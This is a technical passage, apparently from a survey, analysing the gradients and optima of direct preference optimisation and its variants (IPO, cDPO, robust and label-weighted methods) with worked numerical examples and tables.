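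The best-known claims of exploding gradients are about the rejected response, and they hold for hard and soft labels alike. Write π⁺ and π⁻ for the model's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Because the margin contains their logarithms, the derivatives of the DPO loss are

∂L/∂π⁺ = −β(1 − ρ)/π⁺ and ∂L/∂π⁻ = β(1 − ρ)/π⁻.

As the probability of the rejected response, π⁻, falls, 1/π⁻ grows faster than 1 − ρ shrinks when β is below one. The table shows this for β = 0.1, with π⁺ fixed at 0.5 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability.

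| π⁻ | Coefficient β(1 − ρ) | Size of derivative in π⁺ | Size of derivative in π⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.077 | 7.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.020 | 0.040 | 40,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.009 | 0.018 | 180 million |

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) use this imbalance to explain DPO's failures. They name three effects: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected responses, and probability spreads to responses outside the dataset. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) derive the same 1/π⁻ factor and write that it causes "unbounded updates and numerical issues".

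The derivatives are correct, but training doesn't update probabilities directly. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If π now stands for a single token's probability, changing that token's logit changes π at a rate of π(1 − π). Multiplying by this rate cancels the 1/π, so for a token in the rejected response, the rejected term's derivative with respect to the logit is β(1 − ρ)(1 − π), which can never exceed β. Software also normally computes log-probabilities straight from the logits, so it doesn't have to divide by a tiny probability.

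Yan and colleagues make much the same calculation in an appendix. They find that the token-level gradients of the chosen and rejected responses have the same scale, and concede that DPO may not cause numerical instability for a single token. They say the three effects still matter once one considers how each token affects the next, but they don't derive this.

The network's parameters are one step further back. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate how one gradient step changes the rejected response's probability. To first order, with learning rate η and with g⁺ and g⁻ for the parameter gradients of the two log-probabilities, the change is

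Δπ⁻ = ηβ(1 − ρ) · π⁻ · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²).

Here the change is multiplied by π⁻, whereas the derivative above is divided by it. If a response has a probability of one in a million, that probability can fall by at most one in a million, however large ∂L/∂π⁻ has become. Its log-probability can keep falling, but the coefficient limits how fast.

### Why the rejected response can still dominate

Training is likely to act mainly on the rejected response, for better reasons than the 1/π⁻ factor. Cho and colleagues observe that DPO can minimise its loss by reducing π⁻ to zero, whatever happens to π⁺. In their illustration, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to one would add only 0.92 to the margin, while lowering the rejected one's can add any amount. At β = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 requires a margin of 22, so nearly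 all of it has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. The limit on the chosen response's contribution is looser for long responses, since even a good answer usually starts with a tiny probability, but it applies at every token that the model already predicts confidently.

The factor 1 − π in the logit derivative also creates an imbalance between chosen and rejected tokens, which Mao and colleagues describe as negative feedback on the chosen side and positive feedback on the rejected side. The factor shrinks to 0.01 as a chosen token's probability rises to 0.99, and grows to 0.99 as a rejected token's probability falls to 0.01. The rejected token's derivative is then 99 times as large as the chosen token's, mainly because the chosen token's has almost vanished. Mao and colleagues think this feedback causes DPO's instability, and that the shrinking coefficient limits it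 only if β suits the data.

At the level of parameters, the imbalance can lower both probabilities. Jian and colleagues' formula for the chosen response is

Δπ⁺ = ηβ(1 − ρ) · π⁺ · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻),

which is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's is sufficiently longer. Let the lengths be 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them 0.8. In units of ηβ(1 − ρ), the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected one's by −2.4. The margin still widens, by 1.8. Tokens that the model predicts confidently have short gradients and improbable ones have long gradients, so late in training this situation is more likely. When Jian and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chosen response's log-probability first rose and then fell, in line with a change of sign in the bracket from positive to negative.

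They also state that Δπ⁺ − Δπ⁻, the change in the chosen response's probability minus the change in the rejected one's, is never negative. Their formulas contradict this when the gradients are similar. In the example above, with π⁺ = 0.5 and π⁻ = 0.001, the chosen probability falls by 0.3 units and the rejected one by 0.0024. For a pair trained alone, a small step does guarantee a wider log-ratio margin.

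Yan and colleagues' experiments show what goes wrong more clearly than why. Their toy model is a three-layer network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appear in the data. Over 2,000 epochs of DPO, the chosen responses' probabilities rose and later fell, and probability moved to the two unseen responses. The derivative with respect to π⁻ grew by dozens of orders of magnitude as π⁻ collapsed, but that growth follows from the formula, so it isn't separate evidence that the derivative causes the decline. They say the toy model exaggerates the effects, since real DPO training typically makes only one pass through the data.

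Their language-model results are mixed. If a small initial π⁻ causes the trouble, training on rejected responses from another model should do the most harm. They tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models, counting the answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Source of responses in training | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
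| Both from the 33B model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen from the dataset, rejected from the 33B model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Chosen from the 33B model, rejected from a Qwen model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Chosen from the dataset, rejected from a Qwen model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the prediction well, although it wrote none of the responses it was trained on. The larger model's results do not fit well, because its second-best result came from the last row, where it wrote neither response.

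Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because the derivatives of a reward model's loss with respect to the two rewards are equal and opposite. This comparison uses derivatives with respect to different variables. DPO's derivatives with respect to its own implicit rewards, β log(π/π_ref), are also equal and opposite, at ±(1 − ρ). A fairer explanation for any advantage of reward models is that rewards can take any value, while probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the two recorded responses lose between them must go to other text.

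### What clipping and Adam change

Language-model training rarely applies raw gradients. Clipping usually means computing the average gradient of a batch and, if it is longer than some threshold, shortening it to the threshold. This limits the damage from one extreme batch, but it doesn't change the gradient's direction or each pair's share of the update. If a batch contains 15 well-fitted pairs with coefficients of 0.1β and one mislabelled pair with 0.9β, halving the gradient halves every pair's contribution. A pair with an enormous weight would still dominate its batch after clipping, and the other pairs would lose most of their influence. Clipping also leaves gradients below the threshold unchanged, so it cannot stop the small, persistent updates that come from a hard label.

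Adam, which Yan and colleagues used, and its variant AdamW, which Mao and colleagues used, divide a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This division cancels a constant factor such as β, but it can also weaken DPO's built-in brake. If all coefficients shrink to a tenth of their size and stay there while the gradients keep pointing the same way, the steps return to nearly their old size once the running averages catch up. In the earlier single-pair example, each additional nine in ρ would then take about as many steps as the last, instead of ten times as many.

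In practice the averages adjust slowly. With the usual settings, the average of squares covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and a DPO run may be much shorter. One pass through Yan and colleagues' 5,826 mathematics pairs, with a batch size of 80, takes fewer than 80 steps. In a run this short, large early gradients stay in the average until the end and make later steps smaller. Steps also shrink when different batches produce opposing gradients, because these cancel in the running average of gradients but not in the average of squares.

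The slow average also softens sudden jumps. If the gradient has been steady for a long time and then grows to ten times its usual size for one step, Adam's update at that step is about 1.8 times its usual size, and the rest of the effect is spread over the next few dozen steps.

Multiplying one pair's loss by five in a batch of 16 raises its share of the total weight from 6% to 25%. Like clipping, Adam cannot correct this balance between pairs, because it receives only the combined gradient of the batch.

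## Bounding the objective or softening the label

With a hard label, the DPO loss has no finite optimum. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and conservative DPO (cDPO) both create one. IPO replaces the log-odds with a bounded score, while cDPO keeps the logistic loss and lowers the label below one. IPO works with one rating per pair, but its updates have no upper limit. cDPO keeps DPO's limit on updates but needs a trustworthy label probability, and when that probability is near one, small changes in it move the target a lot.

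Papers write these losses in conflicting notation. Here h always excludes β, and β is the number that Azar and colleagues call τ.

### From win rates to a squared loss

Azar and colleagues obtain IPO from their ΨPO objective by setting Ψ(p) = p. A response's score is then its average win rate against rivals drawn from μ:

g(y) = E[p*(y beats y′)], with optimal margin h = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))/β.

Win rates lie between zero and one, so no optimal margin can exceed 1/β, however one-sided the preferences are. The derivation also doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, since responses have win rates even when preferences are cyclic.

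To avoid reinforcement learning, Azar and colleagues turn this equation into a regression:

minimise E[(h − (g(y) − g(y′))/β)²].

A dataset contains single votes rather than win rates. Each vote, I, equals 1 if y beat y′ and 0 otherwise. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proves that replacing the difference in win rates, g(y) − g(y′), with I changes the loss only by a constant, even though the average of I for any particular pair is p*(y beats y′), not that difference. The two losses agree up to that constant when averaged over all pairs, because h is a difference of two terms, one for each response, and both responses are drawn independently from μ. That assumption fails if, for example, a developer takes the chosen responses from a stronger model. The targets then stay finite, but the optimum may no longer be the ΨPO one.

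Each recorded pair enters the average twice, once in each order. In the order chosen–rejected the vote is 1 and the margin is h; in the reverse order the vote is 0 and the margin is −h. The average is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss for one pair:

L = (h − 1/(2β))², or (h − 1/(2τ))² in the original symbols.

Training therefore pulls every pair's margin towards the same finite number, which is 5 at β = 0.1. If a response appears in several pairs, the margins may not all be able to reach that target. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The margin of A over C must equal the sum of the other two, so the three can't all be 5. Least squares gives 3.3 for A over B, 3.3 for B over C and 6.7 for A over C. These are the margins implied by the win rates of A, B and C (5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, counting a response against itself as half a win).

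### Two responses again

Suppose the reference model and μ each give two responses probability 1/2, and a share p of raters prefers the first. The first response then has a win rate of 1/4 + p/2 against μ and the second has 3/4 − p/2, so the optimal margin is (2p − 1)/(2β). At p = 1, the optimal policy gives the first response probability σ(1/(2β)).

| β | Winner's share under IPO at p = 1 | Winner's share under DPO at p = 1 |
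|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 100% |

β controls the optimum again, even for a certain preference. The price is that IPO barely separates strong preferences from each other. At β = 0.1, its target rises only from 4.9 to 5 as p goes from 0.99 to 1, so if raters really do favour some responses by thousands to one, IPO discards that information.

The same β also imposes a stricter penalty under IPO than under DPO. In this example, DPO's optimal margin is at least four times IPO's at every p. At p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the margin is 22 for DPO and 4 for IPO, and IPO would need a β of about 0.018 to match DPO. If an experiment uses the same β for both methods, IPO will therefore stay closer to the reference model, even if no label is near one.

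Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum if the model, the reference model and μ all cover the same responses. The loss is quadratic in the model's logits, and the only change to the logits that never affects it is adding the same constant to all of them, which doesn't alter the model. A language dataset never covers every possible response, so IPO, like DPO, does not determine the total probability of the recorded responses. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, conclude that the KL penalty still fails under IPO. IPO does at least determine the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, which DPO with a hard label cannot.

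Jiang and colleagues propose a different bounded objective. It maximises π(chosen)/(π(chosen) + π(rejected)), which cannot exceed one, plus β times the average log-probability of the text that trained the reference model. It needs that text but no reference model, and it accepts single ratings. However, for any p* above one half, the preference term alone is highest when the rejected response has zero probability. Only the added term can counteract this, and its text may contain nothing like the rejected response.

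### What the finite target costs

The derivative of the IPO loss with respect to the margin is

dL/dh = 2(h − 1/(2β)).

At β = 0.1, IPO's derivative is −10 at h = 0 and −50 at h = −20, and its magnitude keeps growing as the margin moves further from 5. DPO's derivative at the same margins is −0.05 and −0.088, and its magnitude never exceeds 0.1. IPO therefore replaces DPO's infinite target margin with a finite one, but loses DPO's bound on the size of the updates.

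The raw numbers exaggerate the difference because they depend on how each paper scales the loss. Azar and colleagues write the loss with an extra β in front. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) puts β inside the square. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* includes β in h but leaves the target at 1/(2β), which, taken literally, moves the minimum. The table defines h without β for every version and sets β to 0.1.

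| Loss | Margin at the minimum | Derivative at h = 0 | Derivative at h = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2β))² | 5 | −10 | −50 |
| β(h − 1/(2β))², Azar and colleagues | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| (βh − 1/2)², Houliston and colleagues | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| (βh − 1/(2β))², *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* | 50 | −1 | −1.4 |

Raheja and Pochhi's version, (βh − 1)², has its minimum at h = 10 when β = 0.1. Anyone copying a β value from one paper's IPO experiments into another's code should check which loss the code uses.

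A constant factor acts like a change of learning rate, so a coefficient's growth relative to its value at h = 0 is more informative than its absolute size. DPO's coefficient can at most double. IPO's doubles by h = −5, where the margin is as far below zero as the target is above it, and reaches five times its starting value at h = −20. Since the loss pulls every margin towards 5, large residuals should be uncommon. They are most likely with long responses, where a shift of 20 is a small change per token, and with pairs whose margins shift when the model trains on other pairs.

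With the squared loss, the margin h can also diverge under plain gradient descent. If the learning rate is η and the gradient of h has a constant length G, one step on a single pair multiplies h's distance from the target by 1 − 2ηG². When ηG² exceeds one, each step overshoots by more than the last. This can't happen with the DPO loss, because each step moves h by at most ηβG². Gradient clipping and Adam limit the divergence in practice. A Huber loss, which is quadratic near the target and linear far from it, would cap the updates and keep the target for a single pair, but it would lose the exact link to win rates, which depends on the squared loss.

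### Mixing in the flipped label

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed, is DPO with the soft-label loss given earlier. It weights the ordinary loss by p̂ and the loss for the opposite label by 1 − p̂. The coefficient β(p̂ − ρ) reaches zero at ρ = p̂, so the optimum is

h = log(p̂/(1 − p̂))/β.

The target margin is finite for any p̂ below one, but it still rises steeply near one. At β = 0.1, a scoring model that outputs 0.999 where 0.99 would be correct raises the target margin by 23. At p̂ = 1, cDPO is identical to DPO.

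*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* argues that cDPO makes unnecessary updates when p̂ is 0.5, because it forces the two likelihoods into balance. But the balance is relative to the reference model, since ρ = 0.5 means h = 0. cDPO therefore pulls the policy back to the reference model's likelihood ratio, which is what a KL penalty should do when raters split evenly on a pair.

A developer with only single ratings can still use label smoothing, which replaces every label of 1 with 1 − ε for a small chosen ε. All pairs then share the target log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which at β = 0.1 is 22 for ε = 0.1 and 46 for ε = 0.01. Smoothing caps the margin but adds no information about which preferences are strong, and it biases the model where hard labels would have been harmless. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar pairs with 200 dissenting labels, hard labels lead to ρ = 0.8, but smoothing with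 ε = 0.1 gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

*Provably Robust DPO* corrects for noise in the opposite direction. It assumes that random errors have flipped a known share ε of the labels, and removes their effect on average. Writing L(h) for the ordinary DPO loss, the combination whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels is

[(1 − ε)L(h) − εL(−h)]/(1 − 2ε).

The minus sign makes this very different from cDPO. The coefficient is β((1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − ρ), the same as for a soft label of 1.125 when ε = 0.1. For the 1,000 similar pairs, it gives ρ = 0.875, which is correct if errors flipped a tenth of the labels. If the 200 dissenting labels are genuine minority opinions, the correct value is 0.8. One rating per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so ε has to be estimated another way, such as by auditing the labels.

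For a pair that the model can fit separately, this correction makes the original problem worse. The loss has no finite optimum when the label is above one, and the coefficient never falls below 0.125β, whereas DPO's fades to zero. The correction works when a model has few parameters relative to the data, because the model then has to pool similar pairs. The method's guarantee applies to policies that are log-linear in d parameters and trained on n pairs that cover the responses well. Its error bound scales as √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 1.25 at ε = 0.1 and 5 at ε = 0.4, so the noisier dataset would need 16 times as many pairs for the same bound.

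### Soft labels for IPO

The same mixing works for IPO. Weighting the loss by p̂ and its flipped version by 1 − p̂ gives

p̂(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p̂)(h + 1/(2β))² = (h − (2p̂ − 1)/(2β))² + a constant.

The target is now (2p̂ − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, it is 4 for p̂ = 0.9 and 5 for p̂ = 1, and mistaking a p̂ of 0.99 for 0.999 changes it by only 0.09.

For both cDPO and soft-label IPO, a soft label of 0.7 from ten raters gives the same average gradient as ten separate hard-labelled rows, seven preferring one response and three preferring the other. The benefit comes from having several ratings of the same pair, so a developer who has them could keep the hard-label loss and repeat the pair once per rating.

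If only one rating exists per pair, soft-label IPO becomes plain IPO, which still has a finite target. A model that memorises individual pairs will learn the same margin for a preference of 55% as for one of 99%, and will learn the wrong ordering when the single rating reflects the minority view. At β = 0.1, IPO limits each of these mistakes to a roughly 150-fold change in the odds.

### Training against a less favourable label

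A soft label may itself be wrong, particularly if it comes from another language model. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, deal with this by training against the worst label probability within some distance of the recorded one. Earlier robust methods also allowed for the worst case over prompts and responses. Kim and colleagues leave those alone, since the developer can observe them directly, and call the result DPO-PRO. If q is the worst-case probability and δ sets the permitted distance, the objective for one pair is

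minimise over π: max over q of [−q log ρ − (1 − q) log(1 − ρ)], subject to (q − p̂)² ≤ δp̂(1 − p̂).

(The paper uses the letters ρ and p̂ for other quantities.) The bracket is linear in q, so the maximum is always at one end of the range. When the model agrees with the label, so that ρ is above 0.5, the worst case is

q = p̂ − √(δp̂(1 − p̂)).

When the model disagrees with the label, q moves up by the same amount, but no higher than one. The model then trains on q as it would on a cDPO label. Once the model agrees with the label, this amounts to adding √(δp̂(1 − p̂)) · β|h| to the soft-label loss, a penalty proportional to the size of the margin.

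The table gives the optimal margin at β = 0.1, with δ = 0.1, the largest value that Kim and colleagues tried.

| p̂ | cDPO | DPO-PRO | Soft-label IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 31 | 4.9 |
| 0.999 | 69 | 45 | 4.99 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 5 |

At this δ, DPO-PRO ignores weak preferences. For any p̂ below about 0.65, the range of permitted probabilities includes 0.5, so the best margin is zero. Near certainty, DPO-PRO roughly halves the rate at which the target grows, but the penalty falls to zero as p̂ reaches one. Kim and colleagues state that the method reduces to DPO on binary labels, which it treats as ground truth. The same happens to any pair on which all the votes agree. For one dataset, they queried a language-model judge ten times per pair, and ten identical answers would give p̂ = 1 and therefore no penalty.

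They suggest smoothing the labels first if each pair has only one rating. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, q becomes 0.96 for every pair once the model agrees with the label, which is the same as ordinary label smoothing with ε = 0.04.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Houliston and colleagues start from the reward. They assume that a reward model supplies an uncertainty u(y) for each response, and subtract it in the RLHF objective:

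maximise over π: E[r(y) − u(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Following DPO's derivation from there gives the loss

−log σ(βh + u(chosen) − u(rejected)).

The update shrinks when the chosen response is the more uncertain one, grows when the rejected response is, and is unchanged when the two are equally uncertain. A hard label still has no finite optimum, because the added term only shifts the margin by a constant and the loss keeps falling as h increases.

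The paper's preferred version multiplies the reward by e^(−u(y)/T), where T is a temperature, so that uncertainties can't cancel. The loss then multiplies each response's implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) by e^(u(y)/T). If both responses are equally uncertain, this is exactly DPO with β raised to βe^(u/T) for that pair. At the paper's baseline of β = 0.6, a 30% penalty raises β to 0.78. The margin at which ρ equals 0.9 drops to 2.8 from 3.7, but the first update on the pair gets 30% larger, even though the paper presents the penalty as a way to weaken updates on uncertain pairs.

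The effect of the multiplication also depends on the sign of the reward. Shrinking a reward towards zero is pessimistic if the reward is 2, but makes the response look better if it is −2. Under Bradley–Terry the zero point is arbitrary, so the derivation gives no reason to expect caution in general. For the same reason, the constant Z no longer cancels. Houliston and colleagues drop it, arguing that it is usually close to one.

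The method needs several reward models but no extra ratings. Houliston and colleagues trained five on overlapping samples of the same single-rating data and used the spread of their scores. That spread can be small even when people disagree. If raters split evenly on some common kind of question, five well-trained models may all learn this even split and give nearly identical scores.

Their ensemble may not have measured even that separately for each response. The appendix describes scores that sum to one within each pair, so the two responses must have the same spread. The reported averages agree to nine decimal places. If training used those scores, the subtracted uncertainties cancelled in every pair, which would explain why that version performed about as well as plain DPO.

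*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the label with a target from a separate reward model, training the policy so that the reward differences it implies match the reward model's. It also includes a pessimistic version for cases where it is unclear which reward model to trust. The target margin is the reward difference divided by β, so it is finite for any finite rewards and stays fixed while the policy trains. But when each pair has only one rating, the reward model has to learn from the same hard labels, so the size of the target depends on how closely the developer lets the reward model fit them.

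## Weights set by the strength of the label

A soft label can also determine how much a pair counts in training. Several methods compute a multiplier for each pair beforehand, from a soft label, a reward model's scores or a rating of how much better one response is, and apply it to DPO's loss or margin. Some give clear preferences more weight and others give them less. In both cases, a hard label still has no finite optimum, because multiplying the loss or the margin by a positive number doesn't stop the loss from falling as the margin grows. Most of these methods therefore change the effect of weak preferences but do little about near-certain ones.

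### Scaling the loss and scaling the margin

Suppose that a share p of many raters prefers the first response, and that the data contain all their votes. A developer can multiply the loss for every vote by w, or multiply the margin by s:

scaled loss: −w log σ(βh), with coefficient wβ(1 − σ(βh)) and optimum h = log(p/(1 − p))/β

scaled margin: −log σ(sβh), with coefficient sβ(1 − σ(sβh)) and optimum h = log(p/(1 − p))/(sβ).

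The weight w does not change the optimum for a pair because it multiplies the votes on both sides equally. It changes only how much the pair influences model parameters shared with other pairs. The factor s acts as a different β for that pair, so it moves the optimum. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, halving the loss leaves the optimal margin at 22, while halving the margin inside the loss doubles it to 44.

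Both changes halve the first update. The table gives the coefficients divided by β as the margin then grows.

| βh | Plain DPO | Loss halved | Margin halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.038 |

Once ρ passes about 0.85, a pair with a halved margin has a larger gradient than it would under plain DPO. A loss weight with the same effect would have to equal s(1 + e^(βh))/(1 + e^(sβh)), which rises from 0.5 to 5.7 over the rows of the table. More generally, He and colleagues prove that a fixed loss weight cannot reproduce a per-pair β, because the required weight depends on the current margin.

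### More weight for clear preferences

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* puts the soft label inside the margin. Its method, GDPO, replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both:

chosen: π(y₁)^p̂ · π(y₂)^(1 − p̂)

rejected: π(y₁)^(1 − p̂) · π(y₂)^p̂.

It does the same for the reference model. In the logarithm of the ratio, log π(y₁) has the exponent p̂ − (1 − p̂) = 2p̂ − 1, and log π(y₂) has the same exponent with a minus sign. The loss is therefore

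−log σ(β(2p̂ − 1)h).

The averages would need normalising factors to be proper probabilities. The paper assumes that these factors are constant and ignores them, so the derivation motivates the loss but doesn't quite prove it.

| p̂ | Multiplier 2p̂ − 1 | Coefficient at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05β |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25β |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.45β |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50β |

GDPO gives near-ties almost no weight at the start of training and leaves near-certain pairs almost unchanged. It doesn't reduce saturation at the top of the range, and with one rating per pair, where every p̂ is 1, it is the same as plain DPO. It also lacks the protection of cDPO's finite target margin. For any p̂ above one half, the GDPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas the cDPO loss for a 90% preference at β = 0.1 reaches its minimum at h = 22.

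Near-ties don't stay suppressed forever either. In the earlier model of plain gradient descent on one pair at a time, with β = 0.1, a pair labelled 0.55 starts with a tenth of the push that a pair labelled 1 receives, but its push hardly fades. Its margin overtakes the certain pair's when both margins are about 46 and the certain pair has reached ρ = 0.99. Many runs will stop well before that, so near-ties may stay suppressed in practice.

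The paper also sets β higher for GDPO than for DPO, to make up for the smaller multipliers. If β rises from 0.1 to 0.3, pairs with p̂ above two thirds get a larger initial gradient than under the original DPO, and weaker pairs get a smaller one. The paper describes this as implicit filtering. The higher β restrains pairs with certain labels, which now reach ρ = 0.99 at a margin of 15 instead of 46, but plain DPO at β = 0.3 restrains them equally. A comparison between GDPO and DPO at different values of β therefore tests the label weighting and the change in β together.

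The same paper's version of IPO has the loss (2p̂ − 1)²(h − 1/(2β))². The soft label sets the weight on each pair's loss, and the target is 1/(2β) for every pair. Soft-label IPO instead lowers the target for weak preferences.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use GDPO's multiplier outside the logarithm:

−(2p̂ − 1) log σ(βh).

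CW-DPO uses a small language model, with as few as 125 million parameters, trained on part of a human-labelled dataset. This model scores the two responses in each remaining pair, which gives both the direction of the label and p̂. At p̂ = 0.75 the multiplier is one half, so the halved-margin column above corresponds to GDPO and the halved-loss column to CW-DPO. CW-DPO keeps a weak pair's influence small relative to a strong pair's at every margin. Like GDPO, it has no finite optimum for any p̂ above one half, because the small model labels each pair in only one direction.

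Afzali and colleagues chose the sigmoid rather than the raw difference in scores because an unbounded weight might destabilise training. They also describe the weight as well calibrated, but being between 0 and 1 doesn't make it calibrated. If the small model is overconfident, most weights will be close to 1 and the method will differ little from DPO on that model's labels.

### Weights that grow with the reward gap

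The multiplier 2p̂ − 1 can't exceed one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, argue for weights that keep growing. They train networks on tasks such as the knapsack problem, where a program can compute the exact value of any proposed solution. Their loss has no reference model, so the margin m is simply the difference between two log-probabilities, and a constant α plays the part of β. If Δ is the reward gap between two solutions and Δ̄ the average gap in the batch, the weight on the pair's loss is

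1 + λΔ/Δ̄,

where λ sets how much the gap matters.

Their argument for this weighting rests on an example with two pairs. In the first pair, the better solution scores 10 higher than the worse one, and the model gives it a log-probability only 0.01 higher. In the second, the better solution scores only 0.01 higher, and the model gives it a log-probability 50 lower. With α = 0.05, the model probabilities of the correct orderings are 0.50 and 0.08, so the unweighted coefficients are 0.50α and 0.92α. The coefficient is almost twice as large for the second pair, even though its solutions are almost equally good. If λ = 1 and the batch contains only these two pairs, the weights are 3.0 and 1.0, and the coefficients become 1.50α and 0.93α.

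The example works because the reward is exact and maximising it is the purpose of the task. A policy-gradient update, which follows the expected reward directly, would also scale with the gap. A preference probability near one is a weaker reason for extra weight. Everyone may prefer a summary without a spelling mistake, which puts p* close to 1, even though the mistake does little harm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that agreement would still imply a large difference in reward.

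Zhang and colleagues' experiments use a different loss from the one in this argument. It includes both orderings of each pair, with the gap-dependent weight on the correct ordering and a weight of one on the reverse:

−(1 + λΔ/Δ̄) log σ(αm) − log σ(−αm).

This loss has a finite optimum at m = log(1 + λΔ/Δ̄)/α. It is a soft-label loss in which the label probability is (1 + λΔ/Δ̄)/(2 + λΔ/Δ̄) and the pair's total weight also grows with the gap. With λ = 1, an average gap corresponds to a label of 0.67 and a gap ten times the average to 0.92. A label of 0.99 would require a gap 98 times the average. The implemented method thus gives large gaps more influence but keeps their targets moderate, whereas the one-directional weight alone would not moderate the targets.

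*GFRIEND* (2025) uses an M-DPO loss that multiplies −log ρ by log(1 + e^(aΔ)), where Δ is now the difference in "preference level" between the responses and a is a positive constant. There is no ceiling on the weight and no finite target. Tied responses get a weight of 0.69, so near-ties still contribute to training. If a = 1 and Δ is the log-odds of p̂, the weight simplifies to −log(1 − p̂), which is 2.3 at p̂ = 0.9, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1.

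*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) subtracts an offset from the margin, because a hard label records which response won but not by how much. The loss is −log σ(βh − a), where the offset a grows with the strength of the preference. An offset of 3 raises the coefficient at h = 0 from 0.5β to 0.95β, and no offset can raise it above β. Late in training, however, the coefficient is about e³ ≈ 20 times DPO's at the same margin, so the gradient from strong preferences takes longer to fade.

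*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) records which of two preferences is stronger instead of using numerical ratings, and uses the weaker preference's margin as a lower bound on the stronger one's.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine an offset from annotators' strength ratings with a scale q for each prompt. They fit q before the final training run, using five auxiliary models that each score prompts left out of their own training, and keep it between ½ and 2. They then compare two losses:

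−log σ(βh/q − a) and −log σ((βh − a)/q).

With β = 0.1, a = 3 and q = 2, dividing only βh by q doubles the margin needed to cancel the offset, from 30 to 60. Dividing the whole expression by q leaves that margin at 30 and makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the margin on either side of 30. With a hard label, both losses keep falling as the margin grows beyond these values.

### Less weight for clear preferences

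Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite view: a model learns more from close pairs, and obvious ones cause overfitting. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on the reward gap Δ. The gap is positive if the reward model agrees with the label. A coefficient c falls smoothly from c_max, which is above one, to c_min, which is below one:

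c(Δ) = c_min + (c_max − c_min)/(1 + K e^(λ(Δ − T))), with K = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min).

T is the gap above which a pair counts as easy, and c(T) is exactly 1. Here λ sets how sharply c changes near T. The weight is

w(Δ) = σ(c(|Δ|) · Δ)/σ(Δ) if Δ > −T, and 1 otherwise.

Rho's weight is meant to make the optimal βh equal to cΔ, so that training exaggerates small gaps and shrinks large ones. The table shows whether this holds for c_max = 4 and T = 7, which Rho uses in a stress test, and c_min = 0 and λ = 1, which it uses in a proof. The last column assumes that raters vote in the proportions Bradley–Terry predicts and the data contain votes on both sides.

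| Gap | p* | Weight if label agrees with reward model | Weight if label disagrees | Optimal βh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.0002 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 0.83 | 1 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 0.53 | 1 | 11.4 |

MADPO amplifies close pairs mostly by reducing the weight on votes that disagree with the reward model. At a gap of 1, about 27% of votes are expected to disagree, but they carry 1.9% of the total after weighting. The weight on agreeing votes rises by a third. For a preference of 95%, the optimal ρ becomes 0.99999, so the weights produce near-certain model probabilities from preferences that were not near-certain.

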